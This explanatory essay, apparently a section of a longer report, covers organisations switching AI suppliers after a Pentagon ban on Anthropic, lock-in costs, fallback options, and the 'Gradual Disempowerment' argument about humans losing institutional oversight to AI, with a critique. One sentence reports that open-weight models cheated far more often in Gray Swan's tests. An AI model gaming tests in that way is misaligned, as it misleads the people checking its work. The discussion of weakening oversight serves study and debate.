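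Many of these people spoke anonymously, and some preferred Claude, so they may have exaggerated the difficulty. But the move did take longer than the order allowed. The 180 days ended on 2 September, and nine days later Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the transfer of classified work was still unfinished.

An ordinary office doesn't need military certification and could switch much faster. But the ban also affected companies that had no part in the dispute, which was about autonomous weapons. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A coordinator at a company that sells boots to the army could lose her agent as a result.

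### What has to be rebuilt

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The hard part is everything people have built around the model. This is also the main cause of *lock-in*, where an organisation stays with a worse or more expensive supplier because switching would cost too much.

The coordinator's stored instructions are a text file, so she can copy them to another supplier's agent in a minute, but she wrote them to correct one model's mistakes. If that model kept counting cancelled orders, she wrote three times not to count them. She may not have mentioned refunds, because the old model always handled them correctly, and the new one may get them wrong. The new agent also needs its own connections to the order database and her mailbox, which the IT department must approve.

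Users also learn where their AI agent tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, worries that those who switch will keep checking for the old model's errors when the new model makes different ones. Scientific American says this affects power users most, because they have built the most customised workflows.

Suppose a company has 40 sets of instructions for its AI tools, and moving and testing each one takes three hours of staff time at $60 an hour. Switching suppliers would cost $7,200. If the new supplier is $300 a month cheaper, the company needs two years to recover that cost, and prices may change again by then, so it will probably stay with its current supplier. If it had kept a few old reports with known correct answers for each set, moving and testing each one might take only half an hour. Switching would then cost $1,200, which the company would recover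 in four months.

Agents may also reduce lock-in by doing some of the work of switching suppliers. They can rewrite instructions for another product and translate code between programming languages. How much time this saves depends on how long people need to check the results.

The process can also depend on one employee. If the coordinator's agent runs with her permissions, it may stop when she leaves and the IT department closes her account. If it keeps running, her successor may not know it exists until it makes a mistake. At APEX in 1981, the maintainer of an important budget program had never documented it. A successor today could ask an agent to explain such a program line by line, which would have helped APEX a great deal. But the agent couldn't explain why the northern region's figures get an extra day unless somebody had written down the reason.

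Somebody therefore has to take over each tool. The team that relies on it may understand the task but not the software, while the IT department has the opposite problem and may never have agreed to support it. A company could name a deputy for each tool and require them to run it once a quarter using only the written notes. The company would then find out if the deputy can't run it while the tool's author is still there to help.

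### What the fallbacks cost

A company can prepare for the loss of its AI tool in several ways, and each helps with different problems.

| Fallback | Outage | Price rise | Government ban on the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | Helps if it runs on separate systems | Helps if it is cheaper | Helps if the ban doesn't cover it |
| An open-weight model | Helps if it is already set up | Helps, apart from computing costs | Depends on the ban |
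| A manual procedure | Helps with a few urgent tasks | Rarely worth it | Helps with a few urgent tasks |

A second supplier needs its own contract, security review and connections, and somebody has to test the instructions on both systems whenever they change. If each supplier were down for 1% of working hours, independently of the other, both would be down together for only 0.01%. But their outages may not be independent, because two suppliers can rent computers from the same cloud company and two products can use the same model. A company that bought Microsoft's Copilot Cowork as a backup for Claude would still depend largely on Anthropic.

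Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) of an *open-weight model*. A company can run the model on its own or rented computers, so the developer can't switch it off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model on an index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a company that won't use a Chinese model has to accept being about three months further behind.

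The lag of open models behind closed ones grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights in November. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January at four months. Companies with closed models may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

For the Friday report, a three-month lag hardly matters if the best models could already do the job in September. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. But Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and general scores don't measure everything an employer needs. In Gray Swan's tests, the four open-weight models cheated far more often than the best closed model, so someone would have to check the work of an open-weight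 fallback more carefully.

Through Moonshot's own service, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). But a company that buys it this way depends on Moonshot instead. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched an earlier model, because it had run out of computing capacity. A company can avoid this problem by running the model itself, but it then needs powerful computers and people to maintain and secure them. For a small firm, those people could easily cost more than the AI.

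Continuing to do some of the work by hand is the easiest fallback to start, and it keeps people's skills fresh. If a department makes 40 reports a week and does one in four by hand, at 32 minutes more than with an agent, it spends just over five extra hours a week. In a long outage, though, making all 40 by hand would take 40 hours, so the department has to decide in advance which few can't wait. If the company has used the time saved by the agent to take on more work or employ fewer people, its staff may still know how to make the reports by hand but not have enough time to do it.

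Taking over an agent's job partway through is harder still. Di Chiappari (2026), in *What to do when tokens run out*, retells an online story about a consultancy employee who used up his daily token allowance and said he had nothing else to do. The story is only an anecdote. Colleagues might expect him to finish the job himself, but Di Chiappari points out that it could take hours to work out what several agents had been doing. The coordinator could avoid this problem by having her agent save the cleaned data before it writes anything.

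### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Every fallback except the manual procedure replaces one AI system with another. The Pentagon made the same kind of switch on a larger scale. Some staff returned to Excel, but OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The government could drop a supplier it relied on, with some disruption, but it kept using AI.

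Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider where this could lead if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at almost everything. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling or suddenly taking over. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
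2. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that gains economic power can use it to change the law.
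6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to influence them or even to meet their basic needs.

A government needs officials to carry out its decisions, and officials can object, delay or refuse. It also needs taxes, so it has a reason to keep its citizens productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

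Each act of delegation can be sensible. Suppose a lender lets an agent draft its loan decisions, then lets it approve the simple ones, and later stops hiring loan officers. Each step saves money and gets customers quicker answers. But the loan officers could have told their managers that a new rule was ruining good customers, and they might have refused to apply it. The lender loses that safeguard without ever deciding to give it up. A competitor that keeps its loan officers has higher costs, which is why Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out.

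Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because the companies that gain from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Institutions can check one another, as when governments regulate markets, but the paper argues that the same connections can do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape policy and culture. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on a state that has less need of them.

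In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises this account for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He argues that it overstates technology's role and describes a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they think AI will do, and may organise, resist or fight over it long before they become powerless. He expects that such conflicts could themselves be very disruptive.

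Duolingo provides small examples of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. Its users protested against its AI policy, and its staff's doubts later helped to end the review rule. But the company kept its AI tools, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Their reply to the objection about noticing partly answers Jedlička too. It explains why opposition might fail, but doesn't show that it usually will. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, people will have more time to organise opposition.

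The workplace evidence bears mainly on the third step, and it is mixed. People are delegating more, and at the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew, a clear case of a firm reducing human oversight to produce more. But AI is still involved in only a small share of American work hours, and few executives have seen it affect their company's results. So there is little sign yet that companies that keep people in charge are losing to those that don't.

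We can learn much less from this evidence about whether governments would stop listening to citizens they no longer needed. It also doesn't directly measure influence within a company, because surveys mostly count users, hours and tokens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. An employer could start by checking its own records for how often a person changed or rejected an agent's proposals, and whether that person could have done so without asking another agent.
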